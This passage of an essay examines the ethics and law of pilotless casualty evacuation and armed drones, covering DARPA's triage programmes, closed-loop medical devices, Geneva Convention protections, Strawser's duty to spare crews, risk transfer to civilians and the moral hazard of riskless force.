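Hicks and Stoodley (2022), in *Flying Dirty*, extended the argument to battlefields contaminated by chemical or biological weapons, where a crew in gas masks flies badly and may contaminate a helicopter that others need. They suggested treating the wounded as "casualties as cargo", which would keep the flights outside the medical standards. The phrase accurately describes what the aircraft provides, but relabeling patients this way could remove a protection without anyone deciding that they no longer need it.

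It is unclear whether the ban still stands. Scharre doubted that a position paper could bind commanders, because CASEVAC is their responsibility, not the medical department's. The Pentagon nevertheless repeated the ban in its 2013–2038 plan for unmanned systems. An Army researcher later told AirMed&Rescue that the United States did not allow people to fly inside unmanned aircraft. No public document withdrawing or renewing the policy had surfaced by early December 2026. In spring 2026, though, the Army office in charge of autonomous systems asked industry for a ground vehicle that could take supplies to the front line and bring back at least two wounded soldiers, according to Task & Purpose. That request would make little sense under the 2013 policy if the vehicle is meant to drive itself.

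## Medical decisions when no doctor is present

A medic who flies with a patient can examine him, change the treatment as his condition changes, keep him calm and explain the decisions afterwards. When nobody flies with the patient, those jobs go to a doctor on a video link, a written protocol, a device that adjusts treatment by itself or an algorithm that ranks casualties. Each of these works better for some decisions than for others, so this section covers the decisions roughly in the order they come up in a rescue.

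### Whom to fetch first

Even now, someone other than a doctor often makes this decision. Nichols quotes a warning that in a large war a 19-year-old Navy corpsman "may have to decide which casualties are loaded and which will die".

One of two DARPA programmes that could help is the Triage Challenge, a three-year competition that ended in Texas in November 2026. The winner, the University of Maryland's RoboScout team, used drones to search open ground and three robot dogs to search buildings and vehicles. The machines assessed each casualty and sent the medics a map with coloured pins showing who needed care most (Herschbach, 2026, *UMD’s Team RoboScout Wins $1.5M DARPA Triage*). Each heartbeat slightly changes the colour of the skin, so a dog can estimate a casualty's pulse by filming the forehead and cheeks (Infobae, 2026, *Un equipo universitario ganó USD 1,5 millones con perros robot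 y drones*).

UA.News' *Zespół z Maryland wygrał 1,5 mln dolarów w konkursie DARPA* reports that RoboScout and its medics found every casualty, while medics without robots found about half. The team also identified three people who seemed stable but were bleeding internally.

The result is impressive for searching but weaker evidence about medical judgement. The casualties were about 500 volunteers with painted wounds. Actors can't fake abnormal vital signs, so the organisers tested those measurements on people pedalling exercise bikes and on endurance athletes with a resting pulse of about 40, according to TecnoAndroid's *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot*. A fast pulse from cycling is not the same as one from blood loss, and DARPA's programme manager said the models still needed checking against data from real trauma patients. The team also steered its robots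 by hand for nearly 40% of each run.

DARPA's other programme, In the Moment, deals with choices on which competent medics disagree. Developers normally test an algorithm against correct answers, but DARPA (2022) started this programme for fields that have no agreed ones. It aims to measure how a trusted person decides and make the algorithm decide the same way. Kitware, one of the contractors, uses a language model to score each option against attributes of the decision-maker and a separate statistical step to turn the scores into a recommendation (Kitware, *Building AI That Humans Can Trust*, 2026).

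A paper on one such system, *ALIGN* (2025), gives the example of a thief who is more badly hurt than the person who tried to stop him. The unadjusted model prioritizes the thief because his injuries are worse. When prompted to value moral desert, the same model prioritizes the other person because he has more "moral merit".

In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues tested the approach on 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics. They measured how strongly each person favoured blameless patients, patients from their own unit, their own safety, and searching for more casualties over staying with the current one. Participants then rated algorithms whose decisions resembled their own to varying degrees.

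Participants trusted an algorithm more when it decided as they did, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so this similarity explained roughly 5% of the variation in trust. When they had to choose between an aligned algorithm and an unaligned one, they picked the aligned one 85% of the time. That doesn't show that they would rather delegate the decision to a machine than make it themselves, and the study did not measure whether patients would have done better.

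Two of the four attributes also raise a legal problem. Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention, the 1949 treaty on wounded soldiers, allows only "urgent medical reasons" to decide the order of treatment. An algorithm that copies a medic's preference for his own unit, or for casualties he considers blameless, could therefore repeat a breach of the law. The measurements might be more useful for showing medics their own biases.

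Medics may also follow a bad recommendation too readily. In 2012 Kate Goddard and colleagues pooled studies of computerised advice to clinicians and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect in a 2023 experiment in *Radiology*, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced readers were right about 80% of the time when the suggested rating was correct and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%.

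Kitware's system gives written reasons for its scores, partly to reduce bias, but explanations don't always protect people from a biased model. In a 2023 *JAMA* study of 457 hospital clinicians by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, a deliberately biased model cut diagnostic accuracy by 11 percentage points, from a baseline of 73%. When the model also showed which parts of the image had influenced it, accuracy was still 9 points below the baseline. Written reasons might work better, but a medic under fire would have less time to read them than these clinicians had.

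### Whether a patient may fly alone

Someone has to touch the patient to make this decision well. A medic presses the abdomen, rolls the patient over to look for an exit wound and listens to both sides of the chest. The Triage Challenge's rules kept ground robots at least two metres from casualties and drones at least six. Robots are better at rechecking patients, and RoboScout's robots kept returning to casualties after the medics arrived.

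A protocol such as the NATO group's conditions is cruder. An untrained soldier can check whether a casualty is awake and whether the tourniquet is holding, but could easily miss a slow bleed in the abdomen.

A remote doctor can do more if somebody at the scene can follow instructions. In Aachen, Germany, researchers randomised 3,531 emergencies between a doctor who travelled to the patient and one who advised the ambulance crew by video link. The remote doctor was no less safe, according to results published in *Critical Care* in 2023. But the Aachen doctors relied on trained paramedics to examine and treat the patient, and on an unattended flight nobody can do that after take-off. A remote doctor is therefore probably most useful before loading, when a comrade can still hold up a phone and press where the doctor tells him to. A remote clinician can also approve the flight.

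### Treatment in flight

A closed-loop device measures something about the patient, compares it with a target and adjusts the treatment, again and again, without a person approving each change. For a drip that is meant to raise blood pressure, a simple rule would be:

*Flow = A × gap + B × sum of the gaps so far*

The gap is the target pressure minus the measured pressure. The first term responds to the current gap, and the second slowly increases the flow if the gap persists. If A is 2 millilitres a minute for each unit of pressure and the target is 90, the first term alone gives a patient at 70 a flow of 40 millilitres a minute. The flow falls to 10 when he reaches 85 and stops at 90.

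Devices can control blood pressure during surgery better than people can. In a trial published in *Anesthesiology* in 2021, Alexandre Joosten and colleagues randomised 38 surgical patients to have their blood pressure managed by hand or with a computer that controlled the drug used to raise it and advised on fluids. Blood pressure was too low for 21.5% of the operation in the first group and 1.2% in the second. However, these patients were in an operating theatre, with good sensors and an anaesthetist who could take over.

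A wounded man in a vibrating aircraft is a harder case because the cuff on his arm can slip. If it read 60 when his real pressure was 100, the device in the example would give him 60 millilitres a minute, or 900 during a 15-minute flight, when he needed none. Designers can cap the dose and add an alarm, but somebody has to hear the alarm and refit the cuff.

The device can also measure a patient's vital signs correctly and treat the wrong problem. A collapsing lung, for example, lowers the patient's blood oxygen. A ventilator may respond with more oxygen or more pressure, but extra pressure can force more air into the chest, and the ventilator can't insert the needle needed to release it.

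The US Navy's research office has described a device that fits under a stretcher and provides ventilation, fluids, drugs and monitoring. *The Ethics of Robotic, Autonomous, and Unmanned Systems Technologies in Life-Saving Roles* (Ramiccio, 2017) reports the office's claim that the device would keep a critically injured patient stable for at least two to six hours, but gives no trial results. In 2023 the Air Force's research laboratory began exploring a patient pod with similar controls, but Nichols (2024) described the work as still at the information-gathering stage. Nichols adds that medical staff rarely choose the vehicle, so their equipment has to fit an aircraft designed for another job.

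Replacing a medic's physical work may take longer still. In May 2026 DARPA asked small companies for swarms of tiny robots that could form a tourniquet, splint a limb, inject drugs or drag a casualty ten metres, according to Defense News' *DARPA launches search for robot medics to treat battlefield casualties* (2026). A design needs to perform only two of these four tasks, and developers can give the first demonstrations on a dummy. The agency thought the robots might also assist inside unmanned evacuation vehicles.

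These devices do not comfort the patient. The NATO safety criteria, which Nichols reproduces, call for enough light that the patient does not feel he is in a "cold, dark box". A radio link would let a friend or a doctor talk to him, though jamming could cut it off.

### Diverting the flight and stopping care

Pamplin (2026) points out in *DARPA Triage Challenge* that triage continues during the journey. DARPA has also held a competition for algorithms that predict from vital signs whether a patient will need a life-saving procedure. A medic on board could act on the warning, but if the patient is flying unattended, a doctor on the ground could often do little except send the aircraft to a nearer surgeon.

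Diverting the aircraft requires live readings, a working link and someone with authority over both the patient and the aircraft. Under the NATO criteria, contact between the aircraft's controller and a medical coordinator is only "desirable". That may not matter on a 15-minute StarGate flight, but it would on a pilotless Black Hawk an hour from hospital. Software could follow a rule such as "if the link fails, go to the nearest surgical team", but without the link it could take the patient to a team that had moved or already had more patients than it could treat.

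The criteria also limit acceleration to less than twice the force of gravity while a casualty is aboard. Some engineers want a "patient on board" button that would make an aircraft fly more gently. A pilot trying to dodge an attack drone might want to exceed the limit, and he would have no medic to tell him whether the patient could survive it.

Medics sometimes have to stop treating a patient, because he has died or because another patient needs them more. From the ground, a sensor that has fallen off can look much like a stopped heart, so a remote doctor can't reliably pronounce a patient dead. The safest rule is to treat everyone aboard as alive until someone can examine them. This does little harm when the aircraft carries only one patient. But on a larger aircraft with several patients and a limited supply of blood, a device might keep transfusing a dying man while another patient went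 without blood.

Before the flight, an algorithm may classify a casualty as too badly hurt to save, and a mistake there would probably be fatal. *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (2025) describes a system, tested in the Triage Challenge, that is meant to support expert responders and not replace their judgement. Keeping that judgement seems particularly important when deciding whether a casualty can be saved. A soldier who dies in a drone dies alone, and some badly wounded soldiers might reasonably prefer to stay with their friends.

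### When unattended rescue is justified

John Ramiccio, a civilian Army employee who helped write the NATO group's report, argues that commanders have a moral duty to use unmanned vehicles for rescue in extreme circumstances. He bases this duty on three principles. Unnecessary risk, a term from the philosopher Bradley Strawser, applies when an ordinary rescue would put the rescuers in grave danger. Necessity applies when no other option exists. Immediacy applies when no ordinary vehicle is available and time is short.

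The first principle is about rescuers, while the NATO group's test is about whether the flight increases the danger to the patient. Both favoured the drone in Konstiantyn's case, but they could conflict for the man in the previous section who lost a foot, if a helicopter with a medic were an hour away. By the earlier guesses, he would have about a 3% chance of dying if he waited and 6% if he flew alone now. In cases like his, sending the drone would lead to three extra patient deaths per 100 missions. Each helicopter loss would kill two of the four crew on average, so the drone would save more lives overall only if the helicopter's chance of being lost were above about 1.5%.

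Helicopters in Iraq and Afghanistan were lost on about 0.015% of missions, a hundredth of that rate, so both tests would favour sending the helicopter there. At a 5% loss rate, the drone would save more lives, but the patient might still be slightly safer waiting. Ramiccio supports his first principle with the utilitarian argument that a rescue should not kill more people than it saves. That would favour the drone, but a doctor who puts the patient first could disagree. Soldiers routinely accept danger to rescue one another, so the doctor's view is not obviously wrong, though it becomes hard to defend as the crew's risk rises.

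### Consent, abandonment and responsibility

In an emergency, doctors treat unconscious patients on the presumption that they would agree. That presumption is less secure when the patient would fly alone in a pilotless aircraft. In survey experiments that Scott Winter and colleagues published in 2018, Americans were less willing to ride in a driverless ambulance than in one with a human driver, and their emotional reactions explained much of the difference. But the respondents were imagining a road journey, and soldiers who have waited days under fire may feel very differently. Attitudes can also change. Ramiccio relays a complaint from 1903, of unknown origin, that patients would "be alarmed at the idea of being taken off in a motor car".

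Armies could ask soldiers before deployment whether they would accept an unattended flight if they were later unable to answer. Soldiers could also learn then how the aircraft works. Medics would still have to presume consent for civilians and captured enemies.

In medical ethics, abandonment means ending a patient's care without handing him to someone able to continue it. Ramiccio acknowledges the objection that a medic who loads a patient and sends him off alone is abandoning him. According to Nichols, this dispute kept the military from researching unattended evacuation for quite some time and still limits some of the work.

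The abandonment objection doesn't apply to Litvin, who had no medic to abandon him. It's stronger when a medic could have gone along but stayed behind for convenience. A medic who stays because five other casualties need him is doing ordinary triage. Ramiccio also suggests that refusing to send an available drone might itself be abandonment, which is persuasive when nobody else is coming.

In reply to the objection about interrupted care, he suggests that future aircraft could carry closed-loop devices or a seat for a medical attendant. The seat would solve the problem but put a person back in danger. The devices do only part of a medic's job, as the slipped cuff and the collapsed lung show.

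Ramiccio is less convincing on responsibility. His checklist for commanders includes the questions of who owns the aircraft, who controls it and who decides to launch it, but he leaves the answers to future policy. He also points out that under the Feres doctrine, an American legal rule, injured service members generally can't sue the government for harm arising from their service. That might protect a commander from a lawsuit, but it doesn't help the patient's family learn who made the mistake, and it removes one incentive to find out.

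Responsibility is easier to assign here than with weapons that choose their own targets, because a person still decides to load the patient and launch the aircraft. It is hardest to assign if a device gives the wrong dose while the link is down, since the maker, the person who fitted the sensor and the doctor who approved the flight could each blame the others. Armies could reduce the problem by naming one responsible clinician before take-off and recording every reading and adjustment. Clinicians might be reluctant to accept that role for a device they can't override.

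### When the last resort becomes routine

Necessity and immediacy both depend on having no better way to fetch the patient, and commanders and budget officers partly control whether a better way exists.

Suppose an army buys hundreds of evacuation drones and cuts its helicopter medics, so that the typical wait for a medic rises from two hours to five. By the previous section's estimates, the man who lost a foot should fly alone only if a medic is more than about four hours away, so after the cut the drone would be the right choice for him. Patients like him would be worse off, even though every launch would pass the NATO group's test.

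The "last resort" argument therefore holds for each flight but can fail for the policy as a whole. To prevent this, an army would also have to apply the test when it sets its budget, by comparing the drones with the medical service it could otherwise have afforded. Cutting that service might still be justified if the money saved more lives elsewhere, or if medics could not have reached the front anyway. An army could also publish how many patients flew alone when a medic was within reach.

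Military convenience can distort medical decisions even without drones. According to the physician Henry Beecher, American doctors in North Africa in 1943 gave scarce penicillin to men with gonorrhoea before men with infected wounds, because the first group could return to fighting sooner. A commander with a triage algorithm could make the same choice by changing a setting, and medics who followed the algorithm's recommendations might never notice. Whoever chooses the settings should therefore have to sign for them.

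### Whether armies must fetch the enemy's wounded

Under Article 15 of the First Geneva Convention, armies must take "all possible measures" without delay to search for and collect the wounded, including the enemy's. Article 12 forbids wilfully leaving them without medical care. The Red Cross's 2016 commentary interprets the duty to search as a duty to make a real effort, and how much effort is required depends on the danger and on the people and equipment available. Commanders have therefore been able to argue that a rescue was too dangerous.

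Rego's *An Ethical Consideration of Medical Drones in Wartime* (2026) argues that drones weaken this excuse. An officer who once had to risk four medics for one wounded enemy may now risk about $35,000 of equipment, a figure based on the price of a ground robot. Rego also cites a report of a robot that helped evacuate a wounded Ukrainian soldier and a Russian prisoner. He concludes that armies should plan and budget for these rescues, since the Convention does not exempt armies from them because of the expense.

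The basic argument is sound, because what is possible changes with the equipment. Rego understates the remaining danger, though. He admits that operators can be targets and that drone movements may reveal a unit's position, but the StarGate rescues also relied on other troops attacking Russian positions, which no commander would order to collect a wounded Russian.

An enemy casualty may also have nobody to load him into the capsule, and he has good reason to fear an approaching drone. He might still be armed when friendly soldiers open the capsule.

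Rego's argument is strongest after the fighting has moved on, when a wounded enemy lies within reach of an idle robot and mines or stray shells are the main danger. The risk would then be a poor excuse for leaving him there. The argument is harder to apply when one drone must serve both sides' wounded. Under Article 12, only medical urgency may decide the order of treatment, so nationality should not decide who gets the flight. But few armies are likely to follow that rule when their own soldiers are waiting.

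### What the law protects

Article 36 of the Convention protects aircraft that armies use exclusively to move the wounded, medical staff and medical equipment, but only when they fly at heights, at times and on routes that both sides have agreed on. The aircraft must carry the red cross or an equivalent emblem. Neither this rule nor its later expansion requires a pilot on board, so an unmanned aircraft can probably qualify for this protection.

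Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, extended the protection of medical aircraft. The protection it gives depends on where the aircraft flies. Russia and Ukraine are parties to the treaty, but the United States is not.

| Area | Protection under Additional Protocol I |
|---|---|
| Controlled by the aircraft's own side | Applies without an agreement, though warning the enemy is safer near its air defences |
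| The contact zone, where opposing forces meet | Fully effective only by prior agreement; otherwise the aircraft flies at its own risk, but the enemy must spare it once they recognise it |
| Controlled by the enemy | Requires prior agreement |

Most front-line drone rescues take place in the contact zone, where protection is weakest. Nothing published about the Ukrainian flights suggests that the two sides had agreed on routes. An attack drone's pilot would struggle to see a red cross on a small aircraft at night. The Protocol provides for a flashing blue light and radio signals, but these would make the aircraft easier to find for an enemy who ignored the law.

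The Protocol also forbids medical aircraft from searching for the wounded in the contact zone or over enemy territory without prior agreement. That limits Rego's argument, because an army that has to look for enemy casualties there can't use a protected drone without that agreement. It can use an ordinary reconnaissance drone, but the enemy may lawfully shoot it down.

Medical aircraft may not gather intelligence, although they may carry equipment solely for navigation, communication or identification. A medical drone could therefore lawfully use a camera to help it land, but could not send the camera's pictures of enemy trenches to the artillery. The Protocol also requires medical aircraft to obey an order to land for inspection when they fly over the contact zone or enemy territory, but a drone with a jammed link may never receive the order.

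Rego wants protection only for drones that do nothing but medical work, carry the emblem and have limits on their other capabilities. The Protocol is more flexible and lets an aircraft count as a medical transport temporarily if it does only medical work during that period. A cargo drone could qualify for one flight, but not if it carried ammunition and a casualty together. Nichols warns that the legal status of vehicles that do both jobs is unclear. An enemy who had seen the same model deliver shells would also have little reason to trust its red cross.

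The law is less clear about the operator. Article 24 protects staff who work exclusively on finding, moving or treating the wounded, or on preventing disease. Article 25 also protects soldiers specially trained as auxiliary stretcher-bearers, if they are doing that work when they meet the enemy or are captured. Rego compares a medical drone operator to a stretcher-bearer, which is reasonable, but the drafters were thinking of people who carried the wounded themselves. It isn't obvious how the rule applies to an operator who is shelled in a cellar 20 kilometres away.

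Rego therefore proposes dedicated medical operators who never fly attack or reconnaissance missions. This would make their status much clearer, but Ukrainian units are short of skilled pilots and may not want to reserve any for rescue. A dedicated operator's radio signal may also look like any other drone pilot's, so the enemy could attack him without knowing his role.

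## The duty to spare crews, and whether safer force is used more often

John Ramiccio borrowed the principle of unnecessary risk to argue that commanders should sometimes send a drone for the wounded. Bradley Strawser formulated the principle with combat in mind. In *Moral Predators*, a 2010 paper in the *Journal of Military Ethics*, he argued that armed forces have a duty to replace crewed aircraft with drones when certain conditions hold.

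### Strawser's argument

The reasoning comes down to five steps.

1. Anyone who orders a person to pursue a good goal must, other things being equal, avoid exposing that person to lethal risk, unless the risk helps to achieve the goal in a way that safer means cannot.
2. A commander who sends a crewed aircraft into combat exposes its crew to lethal risk.
3. On some just missions, a drone could do the same job without a significant loss of capability.
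4. On those missions, the risk to the crew does nothing to achieve the goal.
5. The commander therefore has a duty to send the drone.

Strawser's wording of the first step, quoted in Olsthoorn's *Killing from a Safe Distance* (2022), also requires that the chosen means not "violate the demands of justice" or "make the world worse". In a passage quoted in the Blog of the APA's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), he applies the conclusion only to a "just action" by the military concerned. He also had in mind only aircraft whose weapons a person controls or can stop.

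The first step in the argument, that commanders should not expose crews to needless risk, is hard to reject. An officer who orders a soldier to defuse a bomb by hand when an available robot could do it equally well wrongs the soldier, even if the bomb never goes off. Strawser compared drones with bomb-disposal robots.

The evidence for the third step is mixed. Strawser cited figures in which drone strikes killed fewer civilians per fighter killed than conventional forces did, according to The Other Side of History's blog post *Review of Strawser's "Moral Predators"* (2024). He also expected drones to be more accurate because they can fly lower than crewed aircraft. But Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed American soldiers and airmen who call in air strikes and found more trust in crewed aircraft, especially when friendly troops were close to the enemy. The duty therefore has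 to apply mission by mission, which is how Strawser framed it.

"Other things being equal" leaves room for cost, but the principle gives no figure for how much money should be spent to reduce danger. A rough figure comes from dividing the $13 million value of a life by the earlier estimates of missions per crew death. By this measure, sparing the crew was worth about $4,000 a mission in Iraq and Afghanistan. In peacetime flying it is worth about $430, so a slightly worse camera on the unmanned aircraft could be reason enough to send a crew. Against strong air defences it can exceed $1 million, which makes the duty very hard to outweigh.

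The principle also covers only *lethal* risk, so the distress of remote crews doesn't count against drones. Strawser dealt with that distress separately. He thought safe crews would be less tempted to break the laws of war, and that officers and lawyers could review every strike on video. He suggested moving pilots closer to the fighting to ease the strain of killing people and then going home to dinner, but this fits badly with his principle because it would put them back within range of enemy missiles.

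Strawser compared two ways of flying a mission that somebody had already decided to fly. Much of the later dispute is about a different question, whether the commander would have ordered the mission at all without a drone.

### Killing without risk

People have objected to killing from a distance for centuries. Gross (2016), in *The New Way of War*, a law review article, recalls that a church council in 1139 forbade the use of archers and slingers against Christians. Knights had reason to dislike the crossbow, because a common soldier could use it to kill them from beyond the reach of their swords. Modern commanders tend to see no problem with distance. Olsthoorn reports that Admiral Gary Roughead, after watching a test of a gun with a range of more than 200 miles, said he never wanted to see a sailor or marine in a fair fight.

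Paul Kahn, a law professor at Yale, wrote *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002) after NATO's bombing of Kosovo, before armed drones were common. He argued that most enemy soldiers have done nothing to deserve death, since many are conscripts and few had any say in starting the war. Killing them therefore needs another justification, which Kahn thought was self-defence. *Just War and Robots' Killings*, by the philosophers Simpson and Müller (2015), quotes his key line, that combatants may injure each other "just as long as they stand in a relationship of mutual risk".

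On Kahn's account, soldiers may kill in war because they are defending themselves, so an army whose soldiers face no risk loses that right. This is a paradox because every army tries to make its wars as uneven as possible. Without that risk, an army is no longer fighting a war but acting more like a police force, and police may not shoot people just for the uniform they wear.

Critics can dispute both Kahn's claim about what counts as war and his claim about who may be killed. It's hard to see why a war should stop being one because some participants are safe. Artillery crews and high-altitude bomber pilots have often faced very little danger from the people they were killing. Strawser called drones "an extension of a long historical trajectory" of moving warriors away from their foes, in a passage quoted in 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014). Kahn could accept the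 comparison, since bombers were his original subject. A Reaper pilot in Nevada is also a lawful target, as The Other Side of History points out, even if few enemies could reach him. Iran injured American airmen at their base while Reapers were flying over its territory, so the war as a whole still put Americans at risk.

The second claim fails because people may also defend others. A police marksman on a roof may shoot a gunman who is threatening hostages, even though the gunman can't harm him. In the same way, a drone crew may kill soldiers who are shelling a town. Strawser's own answer was that someone who fights for a just cause has no duty to share the risk with an unjust enemy. That answer is weaker because, unlike the marksman argument, it depends on rejecting the usual legal view that soldiers on both sides have the same right to kill.

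Some killings are harder to defend this way. In his memoir of the First World War, Robert Graves described declining to shoot a German soldier who was taking a bath, though the laws of war would have allowed it. Olsthoorn cites the political scientist Yvonne Chiu, who thinks such reluctance is a category mistake, because soldiers in war are not owed equal chances. The bathing soldier would also soon have returned to the fighting.

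A suspected militant asleep in a village far from any battlefield poses no danger to a pilot, and it may be unclear whom else he threatens. An attacker who claims to be defending others then has to show who they are. Kahn's argument is more useful as a limit on such strikes than as an objection to drones in general.

### Risk that moves to civilians

NATO's 1999 campaign over Kosovo is the usual example of risk transfer. Gross writes that NATO aircraft flew more than 38,000 sorties in 78 days without losing anyone in combat, partly because they stayed above 15,000 feet. From that height, unguided bombs were less accurate and crews could have trouble telling a farmer's truck from an armoured vehicle. About 500 civilians died. The sociologist Martin Shaw argued that Western armies routinely protect their own people in this way at the expense of local people.

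The just war theorist Michael Walzer thinks soldiers must try to avoid harming civilians, not merely bear them no malice, and must accept some danger to themselves in doing so. *Risk, Military Ethics and Irregular Warfare* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2011) describes the matter more neutrally, as a choice between placing the risk on soldiers, civilians or the mission.

Drones can sometimes remove the need to choose between protecting the crew and protecting the target's neighbours. They can fly low and slowly with nobody on board and watch a house for hours before a strike, so both the crew and the neighbours may be safer. The crew would then no longer help the neighbours by accepting danger, and Olsthoorn sees little point in flying a crewed aircraft that endangers the neighbours more just to prove one's valour. I think most of the neighbours would agree that he is right, though they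 might also ask whether the strike was necessary.

 The benefit also shrinks where air defences are good, because a drone that flies low and slowly there will not last long.

It is still disputed whether drones kill fewer civilians. Gross collects three estimates for American strikes in Pakistan, all covering roughly the decade after 2004. Civilians made up 5.7% of the dead according to the Long War Journal and 18.6% according to the New America Foundation, whose figure includes people of unknown status. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's ranges imply about 16% to 26%. Gross compares these figures with earlier wars, in which civilians accounted for roughly half of all deaths. But whole wars include sieges and the shelling of cities, so civilians would make up a smaller share of the dead in almost any campaign against selected individuals.

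However, Larry Lewis, an analyst at the Center for Naval Analyses, examined classified records of air strikes in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011 and reported in 2013 that a drone strike was about ten times as likely as a strike by a crewed aircraft to cause civilian casualties. Drone crews had apparently received less training in avoiding such casualties, a gap that an air force can fix. Outsiders can't check whether the drones also had harder targets. Still, the comparison covers strikes in the same war and the same year, and it undermines any assumption that watching a target for longer guarantees a better decision.

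### What counts as a fair distribution

Simpson and Müller ask when it is fair to protect one group while leaving another exposed. They start from an example by the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, and add two policies.

| Policy | Risk afterwards | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
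| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F leads to fewer deaths than E, but it makes life five times as dangerous for a million people to protect the rest. Lenman objects that nobody could justify this to the million. Policy G is also unequal, but it makes everyone safer than before. Policy H would be fairer than G, since it spreads the same number of deaths evenly.

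Simpson and Müller wrote mainly about autonomous weapons, but they apply the same test to remotely piloted ones. They think such weapons can resemble policy G, which takes the attacker's soldiers out of danger and reduces the danger to the other side's civilians. Policy H isn't possible, because the machines fully protect only the attacker's soldiers. Simpson and Müller require that the weapons put civilians at less risk than an all-human force would, and that this risk be as low as the technology allows.

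They compare the civilians to villagers in a valley that floods. A dam upstream would reduce the flooding but might burst, and the villagers gain if fewer of them can expect to drown overall. The comparison depends on the civilians already being in danger, as the villagers are from floods. A family in north-west Pakistan in 2004 wasn't living under American bombers, so a drone that was safer than a bomber could still make that family less safe.

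That family's situation should be compared with whatever would have happened without drones. That might have been nothing, or it might have been a ground offensive by the Pakistani army, like the one in the Swat valley in 2009 that drove about two million people from their homes. Simpson and Müller's test gives different answers in the two cases, and nobody can be sure which would have happened.

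### A legal duty to use drones

Gross also argues for a duty to use drones, but he bases it on protecting civilians. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to take "all feasible precautions" in their choice of weapons to minimize civilian harm. Suppose a commander could destroy a target in a crowded town with either a large bomb or a drone's small guided missile. If the missile would cause less civilian harm, using the bomb looks like a failure to take a feasible precaution.

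Gross accepts that no treaty or established custom explicitly requires the use of drones. He thinks lawyers can derive the duty from the general rules and work out its limits case by case.

Gross's duty and Strawser's can require different things. Against tanks in an empty desert, Gross sees no legal need for precision, while Strawser would still want the crew kept out of danger. Dust scatters the laser that guides a Hellfire missile, so in a dusty street a helicopter's unguided cannon may be more accurate, according to a study that Gross cites. Protecting the residents might then mean sending a crew. People have long disagreed about how much danger the law requires soldiers to accept to protect enemy civilians.

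Gross suggests, following the law professor Gabriella Blum, that how much a state owes should depend on its resources, as it does under some environmental treaties. A rich state with drones would then have to meet a higher standard than a poor one without them. That seems fair, but Gross notes that it gives states a reason not to buy drones. He adds that a duty to use drones may imply a duty to develop them, or even to share them. He also asks whether an attack must wait if jamming grounds the drones, or whether the commander may send a bomber.

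### When the war is unjust

The duty Strawser describes applies only if the mission is just, as he said when critics took him to be defending American policy. Crooked Timber's *Philosophy, drone strikes, and conditional arguments* (2012) quotes him as saying that drone use under an unjust policy is wrong even if another weapon would do more harm. The Brooklyn Rail (2016) similarly argues that an obligation to keep soldiers safe is less compelling when their orders serve an unjust end.

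Crews on the unjust side may be conscripts who believe what their government tells them, and their deaths are still a loss. If an unjust bombing raid is certain to go ahead, it's better that fewer people die in it. But protecting the crews also makes the raid easier to order and repeat. Some philosophers hope that soldiers will refuse to fight in unjust wars, but Simpson and Müller note that a government that needs fewer soldiers can more easily ignore those who refuse. Soldiers in no danger also have one less reason to ask what the war is for.

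In practice, requiring a just cause does little to restrain anyone, because governments nearly always believe their own cause is just. Generals on opposing sides who accept Strawser's argument will each conclude that they should use drones. Strawser could fairly reply that every rule about just war has the same weakness.

### Why fewer losses could mean more attacks

Moral hazard is an insurance term for taking less care when someone else bears the loss. A driver whose insurer pays for every scratch, for example, may park less carefully. Drones raise a similar worry, that leaders who no longer have to explain dead pilots will use force more carelessly. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Military Robotics Might Enable Conflict While Reducing Costs* (2019) notes that every decision to put troops in danger has a political cost, and that robots reduce it.

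A simple rule shows the mechanism. Suppose a government attacks when

*gain > own losses + w × harm to foreign civilians*

where *w* is the weight it gives to those civilians, from 0 (none) to 1 (the same as its own people). Say that a crewed attack has expected losses of 10 units and does 8 units of harm to civilians, and that *w* is a quarter. The government counts the civilian harm as 2, so it attacks only if the gain is above 12. A drone brings its own losses down to about zero, and it now attacks for any gain above 2. The full cost of the drone attack, with civilians counted properly, is 8.

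| Gain from the attack | Crewed aircraft | Drone | Does the drone attack do more good than harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | No attack | No attack | – |
| 2 to 8 | No attack | Attack | No |
| 8 to 12 | No attack | Attack | Yes |
| Above 12 | Attack | Attack | Yes |

The drone leads to more attacks, and some of them are worthwhile. The harmful ones, in the second row, happen because the government undervalues foreign civilians. If *w* were 1, the government would launch drone attacks only for gains above 8, and every extra attack would do more good than harm. Danger to the crew had therefore been preventing some harmful attacks, but it had also been preventing worthwhile ones.

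Accuracy can also lower the threshold for using force. Gross warns that commanders who trust a precise weapon may strike in crowded places they would otherwise avoid. He also expects governments to feel less pressure to end a war when none of their own soldiers are dying, and to start treating force as an ordinary alternative to sanctions or diplomacy.

The American government has used the safety of its forces as a legal argument. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 limits hostilities that Congress has not authorised to 60 days, with a short extension for withdrawal. In June 2011, more than 60 days into the bombing of Libya, the Obama administration told Congress that the operation did not count as "hostilities", partly because American forces were unlikely to suffer casualties. Predators took part in that war, but most of the aircraft had crews.

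Strawser answers the moral hazard objection by arguing that any military advantage makes force more tempting, so the objection applies to every good weapon. An essay in Small Wars Journal instead treats moral hazard as one of the few ethical problems that centre on remotely piloted aircraft. Libya supports Strawser on this point. But although drones share the problem with other weapons, it still matters how much they add to it.

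### Polls, wargames and strike records

James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke tested the idea on the American public, first in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, a 2015 study for the US Army War College, and later in their 2018 book *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*. Participants read about a hypothetical military operation and said whether they would support it. The researchers randomly varied details between participants, such as what the operation was for and whether the United States would use drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops, so differences in support should come from those details.

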